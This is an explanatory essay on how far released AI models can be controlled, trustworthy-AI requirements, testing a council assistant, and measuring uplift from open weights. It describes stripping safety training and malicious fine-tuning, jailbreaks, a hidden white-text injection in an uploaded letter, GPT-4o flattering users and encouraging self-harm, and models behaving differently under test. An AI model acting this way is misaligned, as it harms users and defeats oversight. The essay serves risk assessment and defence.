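# Trustworthy AI for everyone and how far released models must be controlled

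## Hosted and downloadable models, and who can still control them

Trustworthy AI is a broad term for AI systems that people can reasonably rely on. Definitions vary, but most require a system to do its task accurately, avoid causing harm, treat people fairly and protect their data. A system meant for everyone also has to be accessible to everyone, and someone has to be able to fix it when it fails. People disagree about how much control this requires, and the disagreement is largely about where a system runs. A company can change a chatbot overnight if it runs on the company's own computers. If the company has published the underlying model as a file, it can release a better version but cannot change the copies other people already have.

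### Weights, and what it means to run a model

Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants are built on neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected computing units. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. During training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Everything the model learns is stored in the weights, including chemistry, grammar and the habit of declining certain requests. An ordinary model does not store dangerous knowledge separately, so a developer cannot simply withhold that part and release the rest.

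The finished weights are stored as a set of files. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model that the American company OpenAI announced in 2019, had about 1.5 billion weights, and today's leading models have far more. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but copying the files costs almost nothing.

To run a language model, a computer loads the weights into memory, turns the user's text into numbers and passes them through the model's layers to get probabilities for the next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights don't change, and the computer doesn't need a connection to the developer. Small models run on a laptop. The largest need expensive hardware and skilled staff, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management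 Framework*, expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the danger from the biggest downloadable models. But they also describe how one capable team can remove a model's protections and repost it for everyone else.

A model is only one part of the product that most people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, filters and access to the web. Much of what keeps such a product safe is in these other parts, which are not included when a model's weights are released.

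### Two ways of offering a model

A hosted model runs on computers its provider controls, so every request made through an app, a website or a programming interface goes through the provider. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it elsewhere. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers publish the weights without the training data or training code. Some models fall between the two, such as those that only approved researchers can download.

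The distinction between hosted and downloadable models is not always firm. A cloud company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, but it then controls only its own service, not other people's copies. A hosted model stays under control only while its weights stay secret. Stability AI launched its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 and planned to release the weights later. They leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

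Downloading a model gives people benefits that a host has trouble offering. A hospital can keep patient records on its own premises. A clinic with a poor internet connection can work offline, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can fine-tune the model (train it further) for their own use. Outside researchers can inspect the weights directly and check a developer's claims. Nobody can take a downloaded model away from its users, which is an advantage if trustworthiness includes being available when people need it.

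### The levers, and what a download does to them

Control after release is the power to decide who uses a model, for what, in which version, and whether it keeps running. A host has a few ways to exercise that control. Toh and Jain (2026) list most of them in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* and conclude that the host loses each one over any copy that is downloaded. They are right about the copy, though some of these controls leave the host with more remaining influence than others.

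Several other controls depend on monitoring. A host can log requests and answers and look for patterns, such as a customer splitting a harmful task into a series of innocent-looking questions. A downloaded model can run without sending records of its use to anyone. Its developer can still examine altered versions that people post in public, or study abuse of comparable hosted products and guess that downloaded models are abused in similar ways. Tse and colleagues recommend both but concede that neither fully replaces monitoring by a host.

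Rate limits cap how much output anyone can get from a model in a given time. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes caps on prompts per hour, on the number of users and on the number of applications that use one model. These caps suit harms that grow with volume, such as mass-produced misinformation. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine is limited only by their hardware.

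Blocking can apply to individual requests and answers, or to whole kinds of use. A host can use a filter to stop an answer that looks like malware, or forbid customers to use the model where a failure could kill people. A developer can publish the same filter alongside downloadable weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who has the model can trivially switch the filter off.

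Closing accounts controls who can use a hosted model. The host can bar a single abuser, or cut off everyone except an approved list so that, for example, an emergency service stays connected while the host investigates. This requires knowing who the customers are, which is harder when they reach the model through another company's app. Someone running a downloaded copy has no account to close. The licence may forbid what they are doing, but it takes a court or a regulator to enforce it.

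The difference in control is clearest when a model is updated. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a correction, but each holder decides whether to install it, and a person who likes the flaw will keep the flawed version. However, the flaw in GPT-4o had also arrived through an update, so the same control had let OpenAI spread it to people who never asked for a change.

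A developer that hosts a model can withdraw it as a last resort. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours in 2016 because of its offensive messages, and Meta removed Galactica, a model for scientific writing that invented facts, after three days in 2022. OpenAI has no equivalent option for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Casper and colleagues put its downloads at more than three million a month. OpenAI could stop offering the files, which would put off casual users, but existing copies would still work. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their scheme to models whose developers still control access, and call its restrictions "largely unenforceable" for other models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before release matters more because release is irreversible.

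A company that can shut down its model may not use that power well. Tay and Galactica went offline before anyone had come to depend on them. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could do serious harm, and it could send customers to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues expect both risks to make companies hesitate. Hosts also often know little about the applications that use their models.

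### Four kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing or assisting harm. Some safeguards are trained into the model's weights. After a model's initial training, developers train it further to refuse certain requests. People rate its answers, and the training makes well-rated behaviour more likely. Developers also train it to resist known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past the safeguards. New jailbreaks still keep appearing for both hosted and open-weight models.

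Trained refusal has the advantage of staying with a model when it is downloaded, but users can then weaken or remove it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 in computing costs. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own paperwork may damage this safeguard without noticing.

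Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model, that check requests or answers and can block them. A host can run them on all traffic. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose whether to run classifiers, so they help a conscientious app builder prevent accidents but can't stop someone who leaves them out.

Before granting access to a model, a provider can ask who wants to use it and why. These checks range from confirming an e-mail address to requiring proof of identity and institutional purpose. A host can repeat the check or revoke access later. With downloadable weights, the provider checks only once, before sharing the files, and the check does not cover anyone who later receives a copy from someone else.

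The host's staff and software later review usage records to find abuse that the immediate checks missed because it only shows across several requests. They then close accounts and improve the classifiers. Users lose some privacy because the host must keep records of what they wrote. Running the model at home avoids that loss of privacy but also removes this safeguard.

Tse and colleagues state that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are out. That claim may need qualifying, because in their own framework they rate removing hazardous material from the training data as more durable than anything added afterwards, since a user cannot easily bring out an ability the model never acquired. Even so, most of what protects a hosted model's users, and protects other people from those users, stays on the host's computers when the weights are released.

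### Who holds some control

One company often develops a hosted model, hosts it and builds the app, and is responsible for nearly everything. Releasing a model's weights openly spreads these roles across many people and organizations. Before publication, the developer still decides what goes into the training data, which tests to run and whether to publish. After that, it can offer advice and new versions.

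Model repositories are websites where people find and download weights. The best known are Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. Repositories can require registration, attach warnings and delete models made for harmful purposes. Deletion stops many casual users, but determined ones can find copies elsewhere. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions also tend to get lost when someone modifies a model and uploads the result under a new name.

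A cloud host that serves an open-weight model to customers has all the controls described above over its own service, and it is the obvious place to control models too large for a private computer. App builders choose the model and version, and decide whether to add filters or install corrections. The user of a finished app can do little except stop using it, but a user who runs the weights privately has sole control of that copy.

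States can bind any of these parties that they can identify and reach. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company that modifies a model becomes its "provider", and takes on a provider's duties, if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is still unsettled who is responsible when a stranger uses an open-weight model to cause harm. A state can order a cloud company to stop serving a model far more easily than it can find a file on a private disk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights with encryption software, which spreads as easily as any other file, and contrasts both with centrifuges, which inspectors can trace. It therefore recommends moving control towards the chips that models run on.

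### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek R1

OpenAI was already trying to keep some control over a release in 2019. It feared that GPT-2 would be used for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, so it published the model in four sizes between February and November, smallest first, and studied the effects between releases. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse but acknowledged that the most skilled actors are hard to observe. Meanwhile, other people had reproduced the model. A student in Munich decided not to publish the result, but a group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that the model could be reproduced.

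In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. Within days, CyberScoop reported, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. The leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Meta that June to complain of "seemingly minimal protections", though they acknowledged that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek deliberately published the weights of R1, which matched OpenAI's hosted model o1 on a number of benchmarks. Anyone, including safety researchers outside the large companies, could now take apart a model close to the best available. Open-weight models have since trailed the leading hosted ones by months.

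Toh and Jain conclude that the most capable models should not be downloadable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* replies, in effect, that closing access alone would push the problem into places that are harder to see and govern. Both positions assume that some control is worthwhile, but each form of control takes away some privacy, independence or access. Which controls does trustworthiness require, and what would be lost by using them?

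## What a system for everyone must do, and how to test it

It is hard to say which controls a trustworthy system needs without saying what the system has to do. Governments and standards bodies have written lists of requirements that agree fairly well but contain almost no numbers. A city council that wants an assistant for its residents still has to decide how often the assistant may be wrong, for whom, and how quickly someone must fix a mistake.

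### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, while trustworthiness depends on whether the system does its job and whether the organisation behind it puts things right when it doesn't. People can trust a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in a confident tone and distrust a dull program that checks tax forms without error.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, report that 66% of people in a global study use AI regularly and on purpose. BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* reports that 58% of respondents in the same study considered AI untrustworthy. The two shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must regularly use something they consider untrustworthy. Regular use is therefore poor evidence that people trust a product, and worse evidence that it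 deserves their trust. About half the respondents also said they don't understand AI, or when and how it is used, which makes their distrust hard to interpret too.

The newest large survey of trust concerns AI in government. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, ran it in 2025 and published the results in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, and the OECD counted a rating of 6 or more as confident. On average across countries, 43% were confident that services would be better tailored and 42% that costs would be lower. Fewer were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas (37%), that the treatment would be fair (35%), that agencies would be open about their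 use of AI (34%), or that they would protect personal information (32%).

About 35% of respondents were not confident in any of the six outcomes. The OECD labels this group "very skeptical", which probably overstates their hostility, because someone who chose the midpoint for every question is grouped with someone who chose zero. Neutral and "do not know" answers together reached about 25%. The question was also about what agencies could do in future, so many people were guessing.

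Attitudes to AI can shift without any system getting better or worse. ISCA, Singapore's institute of accountants, reports that AI products made 50% of respondents nervous in a 2026 Ipsos poll, down from 53% a year earlier. In the OECD survey, people who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, whatever that use was like. A survey can show a council what its residents worry about, but not whether its assistant answers questions about housing benefit correctly.

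### Three lists of requirements

Three well-known lists are meant to describe what the system itself should be like. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out seven requirements that the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented in April 2019. A month later the OECD's member governments adopted five principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They revised the text in 2023 and 2024, and the OECD counts 47 adherents. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, listed seven characteristics in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is voluntary.

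| What the system needs | EU expert group | OECD | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable |
| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Safe |
| Security | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Secure and resilient |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Part of human rights and democratic values | Privacy-enhanced |
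| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Part of human rights and democratic values | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Explanation | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable |
| Someone answerable | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Within two of the principles | No separate heading |
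| Benefit to society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No separate heading |

The lists overlap heavily and differ mostly in what they make explicit. Under the European list, which goes furthest on inclusion, a system should be accessible to everyone regardless of disability, and people it harms should have an accessible way to seek redress. The OECD text is more specific about failure. Since 2024 it has called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. A downloaded model can also meet this requirement if whoever runs the copy is able and willing to intervene.

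NIST's framework gives the most help with measurement. It recommends test questions that represent the conditions of expected use, counts of both false alarms and misses, and, where useful, separate results for different parts of the data. It also warns that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so strong security does not make up for treating people unfairly.

The American list may change because NIST is revising its framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction does not mention fairness itself, and buyers could still compare error rates between languages, but the revision could weaken the expectation that they do so.

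None of the three lists sets a passing score. NIST says it does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable and leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment. The OECD principles rule out "unreasonable" safety risks but give no figure for what is reasonable. None of the lists has a separate heading for continued availability, although NIST treats it as part of security and the European group asks for a fallback plan. A buyer can't get the missing numbers from the main international review of AI risk either, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed its 2026 edition to risks emerging from the most advanced systems and left bias and privacy to other assessments.

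### An assistant for a city council

Suppose a council buys an assistant that answers residents' questions about housing benefit, school places and rubbish collection. The pass marks below are invented. A real buyer would set its own before seeing the results, and make them stricter where a mistake could do more harm.

To test accuracy, council staff collect questions from past calls and letters, agree on the right answers, and mark the assistant's replies against them. The pass mark is 95%. To be fair, the score should count every question the assistant was supposed to be able to answer, including those it declines. Otherwise, an assistant that answers 60% of questions and gets 99% of those right would pass, despite helping only about 59% of the people who asked. Some residents should also type their own questions, because residents leave out details that an official would include.

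The assistant scores 97% and passes. But 5% of its users write in a minority language, and in that language it is right only 85% of the time. If everyone asks equally many questions, the accuracy for the other 95% of users, *x*, follows from the average:

0.95*x* + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.97, so *x* ≈ 0.976

The majority gets correct answers 97.6% of the time, barely above the published average. Users of the minority language get wrong answers about six times as often, and they receive a quarter of all wrong answers while asking only a twentieth of the questions. The average is almost useless for detecting this gap. If accuracy in the minority language fell to 60%, overall accuracy would still be 95.75%, and the assistant would still pass.

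So the council needs a separate pass mark for each language, and enough questions to apply it. Suppose the 85% comes from 200 test questions. The usual approximation for the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05

The true figure is therefore probably between 80% and 90%. A test of 1,000 questions drawn in proportion to use would include only 50 in the minority language, and the margin would be about 10 points either way. Testers have to include more questions from small groups than a proportional sample would. Getting the margin down to 2 points takes about 1,225 questions in that language, which is expensive because someone who knows both the language and the benefit rules has to check each answer.

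A sensible rule is that the whole range must lie above the pass mark. If the mark is 90% in every language, an assistant that answers 190 of 200 questions correctly passes, because the bottom of its range is about 92%. An assistant that answers 182 correctly scores 91%, but the council can't yet tell whether it meets the standard. The council can pay for more questions or keep human staff on that language in the meantime.

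The margin of error accounts only for chance in which questions the testers drew, so it doesn't cover a bad choice of questions. If the staff translated all 200 questions from the majority language, the test may miss the spellings, dialect and mixed-language messages that residents use.

Besides comparing languages, testers can check fairness by sending pairs of questions that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the name of the person asking, and counting how often the advice changes. People who use screen readers or have trouble reading should try the whole service. The council might require that there be no unexplained differences in advice about money or housing, and that the completion rate for disabled users be within 5 percentage points of everyone else's.

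### Safety, privacy and security

Some failures are too serious to measure by the percentage of correct answers. Residents will include children, and people who ask about rent arrears while thinking about suicide. Specialists in child protection and mental health can write test conversations in which a user's age or suicidal thoughts emerge gradually, sometimes over many messages. To pass, a system must never encourage harm, and must correctly refer the user to a person or an emergency service in every conversation that calls for it.

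A system that fails in 1% of such conversations still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. So if the council sees no failures in 300 conversations, it can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure. Testers also have to repeat the tests after each update, since an update introduced GPT-4o's encouragement of self-harm.

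To test privacy, testers can enter records of invented residents, with invented debts and illnesses, and then use other accounts to try to extract the details. They should also ask for a record to be deleted and then check the logs and backups for it. The system fails if it leaks any of the invented records or if the deleted record remains anywhere after the promised date.

Security testers try to jailbreak the assistant and hide instructions in documents that a resident might upload, such as a letter with an instruction in white text to reveal the previous user's details. No attack should reach another resident's data, but passing this test shows only that these testers did not succeed with these methods. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating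 AI systems. The security requirement should therefore include a deadline for repairs as well as a test before launch, for example 24 hours to block a serious attack after someone reports it. The provider can make these repairs on a hosted model, but the council or its contractor must make them on a local copy.

### Explanation, complaints and availability

The OECD principles call for information that lets people adversely affected by a system understand its output and challenge it. A council can test both by giving a group of residents an answer that refuses a benefit, with its explanation, and asking them which rule the decision rests on and what change in their circumstances would alter it. If four out of five can answer, the explanation passes. Staff must separately check that the rule exists and supports the answer, because a language model can produce a clear and persuasive explanation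 that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

Complaint handling is easy to test with people posing as residents, who report errors the council already knows about and record how long it takes to reach a member of staff who can change the outcome. The limit might be five working days for ordinary mistakes and one day for a threatened eviction. The council should then ask the assistant the same question again, because apologising to one resident doesn't stop the assistant from repeating the mistake to the next.

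Availability is usually measured as the share of time a service is working. A promise of 99.5% allows about 44 hours of failure a year, which matter more if they all fall in the week before a benefits deadline than if they fall at night. Providers often leave planned interruptions out of the figure. A buyer should count them, along with any time the provider suspends its model, because residents can't get answers during an outage even if the provider has a good reason for it. The council should switch the assistant off for a morning to see whether the telephone line can handle the extra calls.

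That line is also part of making a system for everyone. AI use varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that over half the population used it in some countries, but probably under 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The OECD recommends that governments keep several channels open so that AI services do not exclude people.

### Whether the test matches real use

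Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, which may include published test questions and their answers, so a high score may not mean that a model will serve residents well. Keeping some questions unpublished helps. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST launched a platform in July 2026 that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A general grade helps a buyer draw up a shortlist, but it can't replace questions about the council's own rules.

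A harder problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which Bengio and colleagues list among the main developments since their 2025 edition. Their main worry is that testers might miss dangerous abilities. The more ordinary worry with the council's assistant is that it may handle an obvious test question about self-harm more carefully than a real resident's rambling message. Making test questions resemble real messages reduces this difference. The only direct check is to look at what the assistant tells residents after launch, and this is where the requirements start to conflict.

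### Where the requirements collide

Finding rare failures means reading a lot of private conversations. If the assistant gives one dangerous answer in every 10,000 conversations, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, reviewers need to read about 30,000, including many about debts, illnesses and family quarrels. Software can first pick out suspicious conversations and remove names, and the council can limit how long it keeps the conversations, but someone still has to read some messages that residents thought only a machine would see.

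Testing for fairness sharpens the conflict with privacy. The council can't compare error rates between groups without recording who belongs to which group, and in a small group a few details may be enough to identify a person. NIST points out that privacy techniques can also make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which affects fairness. Data from speakers of the minority language are sparse. A panel of residents who volunteer to share their conversations would avoid some of these problems, but they may be more confident users than the neighbours they represent.

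Making an assistant more cautious can also make it less useful. An assistant that refers every difficult question to the telephone line will rarely give a wrong answer, but many residents will give up before anyone answers. A filter strict enough to stop every harmful reply will also block harmless ones, perhaps including a reply to someone trying to help a suicidal friend. Each safety test should therefore include harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. The council can set a limit for each kind of mistake and reject any assistant that exceeds either limit.

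Choosing between a hosted and a local model creates a third conflict. If the council runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it keeps residents' messages in the building and controls every update. But it must also install each correction and run the tests again, and a small council may have nobody to do that. NIST warns that organisations adapting a ready-made model may not recognise that their own use carries risks the developer did not foresee.

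A host can correct a fault for every customer at once, but only if it knows about the fault and considers it worth fixing. Wrong answers in one council's minority language may go uncorrected for a long time. A buyer of a hosted service can ask for notice of updates, continued access to the old version for a period, and a deadline for repairs. A buyer of a local system can set a contractor the same repair deadline. Either buyer can test the arrangement by reporting a planted error and timing how long the correct answer takes to reach residents.

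More measurement will not settle these conflicts. The council can use tests to find out how many extra failures it would catch by reading twice as many conversations, but it must still judge whether that is worth the intrusion. NIST advises resolving such trade-offs openly, with a justification that others can examine. For a public body, that means publishing the marks it chose and its reasons before residents start to use the system.

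### Are the lists too vague to bind anyone?

Any company can claim to follow all three lists. The company behind the council's assistant could truthfully say it had considered fairness, even though the assistant got one in seven answers wrong in a minority language. Such claims are easy to make under these texts. The OECD qualifies its duties with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible", and an OECD recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force. NIST's framework is voluntary. The European expert group turned its requirements into a detailed checklist in 2020, but developers assess themselves against it.

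The objection describes the lists correctly, but it does not follow that they should have contained numbers. An error rate of 3% might be tolerable for questions about rubbish collection but would be appalling for doses of medicine, so no single threshold could serve both. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, the OECD principles are non-binding so that governments can tailor them in their own regulation. Any effect the principles have then depends on governments doing so.

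The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has made a start with a framework for its bank examiners. OCC (2026) covers uses including credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service under the label "Super Intelligence", which NIST now also uses as the heading for its page on AI. Its 16 components include permitted uses, privacy, testing, performance monitoring, resilience, outside suppliers and internal audit. An examiner can ask to see a bank's test records, and a bank that has none will find it hard to argue that it tested the system. The framework goes well beyond a statement of values, but it calls its controls and risk tiers illustrative, so much still depends on the examiner.

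Public buyers can go further by writing numerical requirements into contracts. The council can make payment depend on 90% accuracy in each language, reserve the right to rerun the tests without warning, and end the contract if the supplier misses a repair deadline. These terms bind the supplier even if the principle behind them is not legally binding. Legislators can turn the same requirements into legal duties.

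This works less well where the buyer is weak. A small council can't dictate terms to one of the largest technology companies, and may have to accept a standard contract with no mention of minority languages. Several councils buying together, with a shared set of test questions, would have a better chance. With an open-weight model there may be no contract with the developer, only a licence included with the files. The pass marks then apply to whoever runs the copy. If the council runs it, the council has set the standard, run the system and marked the results, so residents have good reason to want someone else to check.

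## Measuring how much danger a release adds

A council that tests its own assistant is protecting its own residents, but much of the danger from a published model comes from misuse by strangers and falls on people who have never used it. Before a release, the developer needs to know how much more harm those strangers could do with the model than they can already do without it. Testers have a workable procedure for estimating this, but the result depends heavily on what they compare the model with.

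### From a list of harms to a decision

Testers choose the harms that worry them. They then test the model without its safeguards, compare the results with what people can already do without it, and decide whether to release it.

Choosing which harm to measure also means choosing which attacker to consider, because a model that writes convincing scam e-mails may help a beginner a lot and an experienced gang hardly at all. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It finds that developers often leave these assumptions unstated. As a result, two companies can both report a test for "cyberattacks" when one assumed an amateur attacker and the other an intelligence agency.

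In the cheapest tests, the model attempts tasks that a computer can mark. These automated tests are easy to repeat, but they don't measure what a person could do with the model's help. Developers also pay experts to try to get dangerous help out of a model, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Uplift trials measure the added danger most directly. Some volunteers use the model, others use only ordinary tools, and researchers compare how well they do. These trials are slow and expensive, and because the volunteers can't commit the actual crime, they do a harmless task that resembles it.

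Removing the safeguards before testing matters most for downloadable models, because one that refuses a dangerous request may still have an ability that an attacker will soon uncover. With a hosted model, testers can learn something from refusals about what customers will experience.

The decision is easier to defend if the developer has set a limit beforehand. Many large companies have published policies with such limits, nearly all of which cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month Anthropic, an American developer of hosted models, acknowledged that despite extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately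 well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

An attacker who has a model's weights can remove its refusals and also train it to be better at causing harm. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried this kind of training themselves. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues described the method, which they called malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

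The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to improve it in biology and cybersecurity. In biology it practised on tasks related to creating biological threats and could search the web. In cybersecurity it practised on capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. The researchers compared the resulting model with other open-weight models and with o3, then one of OpenAI's best hosted models.

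The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields, and o3 itself was below the level OpenAI's policy classed as "High" risk. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, though, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not advance them substantially, and it released the model.

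This was a much harder test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting refusals. But the developer was testing its own product and could only use the training methods available in 2025, whereas anyone who has the weights can try again later with better methods.

Further training can make a model much better at hacking, as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai shows. Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3* states that the model has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that all the improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai calls this an "emergent" ability that developed faster than it expected. That is slightly odd, because Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise.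 The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public by then. Few criminals could match Z.ai's staff and computers, but testing GLM-5.2 without further training would have badly underestimated how capable a skilled team could make it.

### How far open-weight models lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Tests of today's closed models therefore give some warning of what people will be able to download later, and the lag is an estimate of how much later.

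*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the lag in cybersecurity in July 2026. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest required ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

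AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. One network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a hosted model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 because the model lacked the hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

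A later estimate falls at the upper end of that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI and found GLM-5.3 to be six to seven months behind.

How far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones seems to depend as much on the choice of tests as on the subject. Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models lag further in hacking than in general ability, where its index showed an average lag of four months in early 2026. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found the opposite for GLM-5.2. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model matched a hosted model from four months earlier in cybersecurity and one from six months earlier overall.

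One reason is that developers can train on published test questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow this pattern. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91.4%, against 90.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus. The two tests measure different skills, so exposure to the questions probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run open-weight models through outside companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies sometimes run the models badly.

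The lag also depends on which closed models the testers count. It can be longer if they include models that companies offer only to selected customers or don't release at all.

Every figure also measures a past lag. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores 4.3 months later. Nobody could have measured that lag in October 2024, because R1 did not exist yet. Likewise, nobody can yet measure how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, and a sudden advance can make a forecast based on past lags wrong. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 and restricted to selected security teams, was about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tests. AISI warned in July that its own figure was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

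Judging danger from a lag in months requires some idea of how fast abilities are growing. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research that rated models by the length of the hacking tasks they could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. Since 2024 that length had doubled every 5.7 months, and open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind the best closed models. On those figures, open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long. If abilities grew more slowly, the same lag would matter less.

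### GLM-5.3 and the count of working exploits

An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, for example to steal files or take over a computer. Several evaluators use ExploitBench to measure how well a model can build exploits. This public benchmark is based on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the official fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can.

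CAISI's version gives credit for partial progress. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI turned off the hosted models' external filters for this test but left every model's trained refusals in place. In a separate check on ten of the tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused, so refusals probably did not lower its score much.

Later in July, UK AISI and US CAISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. A week earlier, CAISI had published a score for GLM-5.2 that was nearly three points lower, so a difference of two or three points is too small to base a release decision on.

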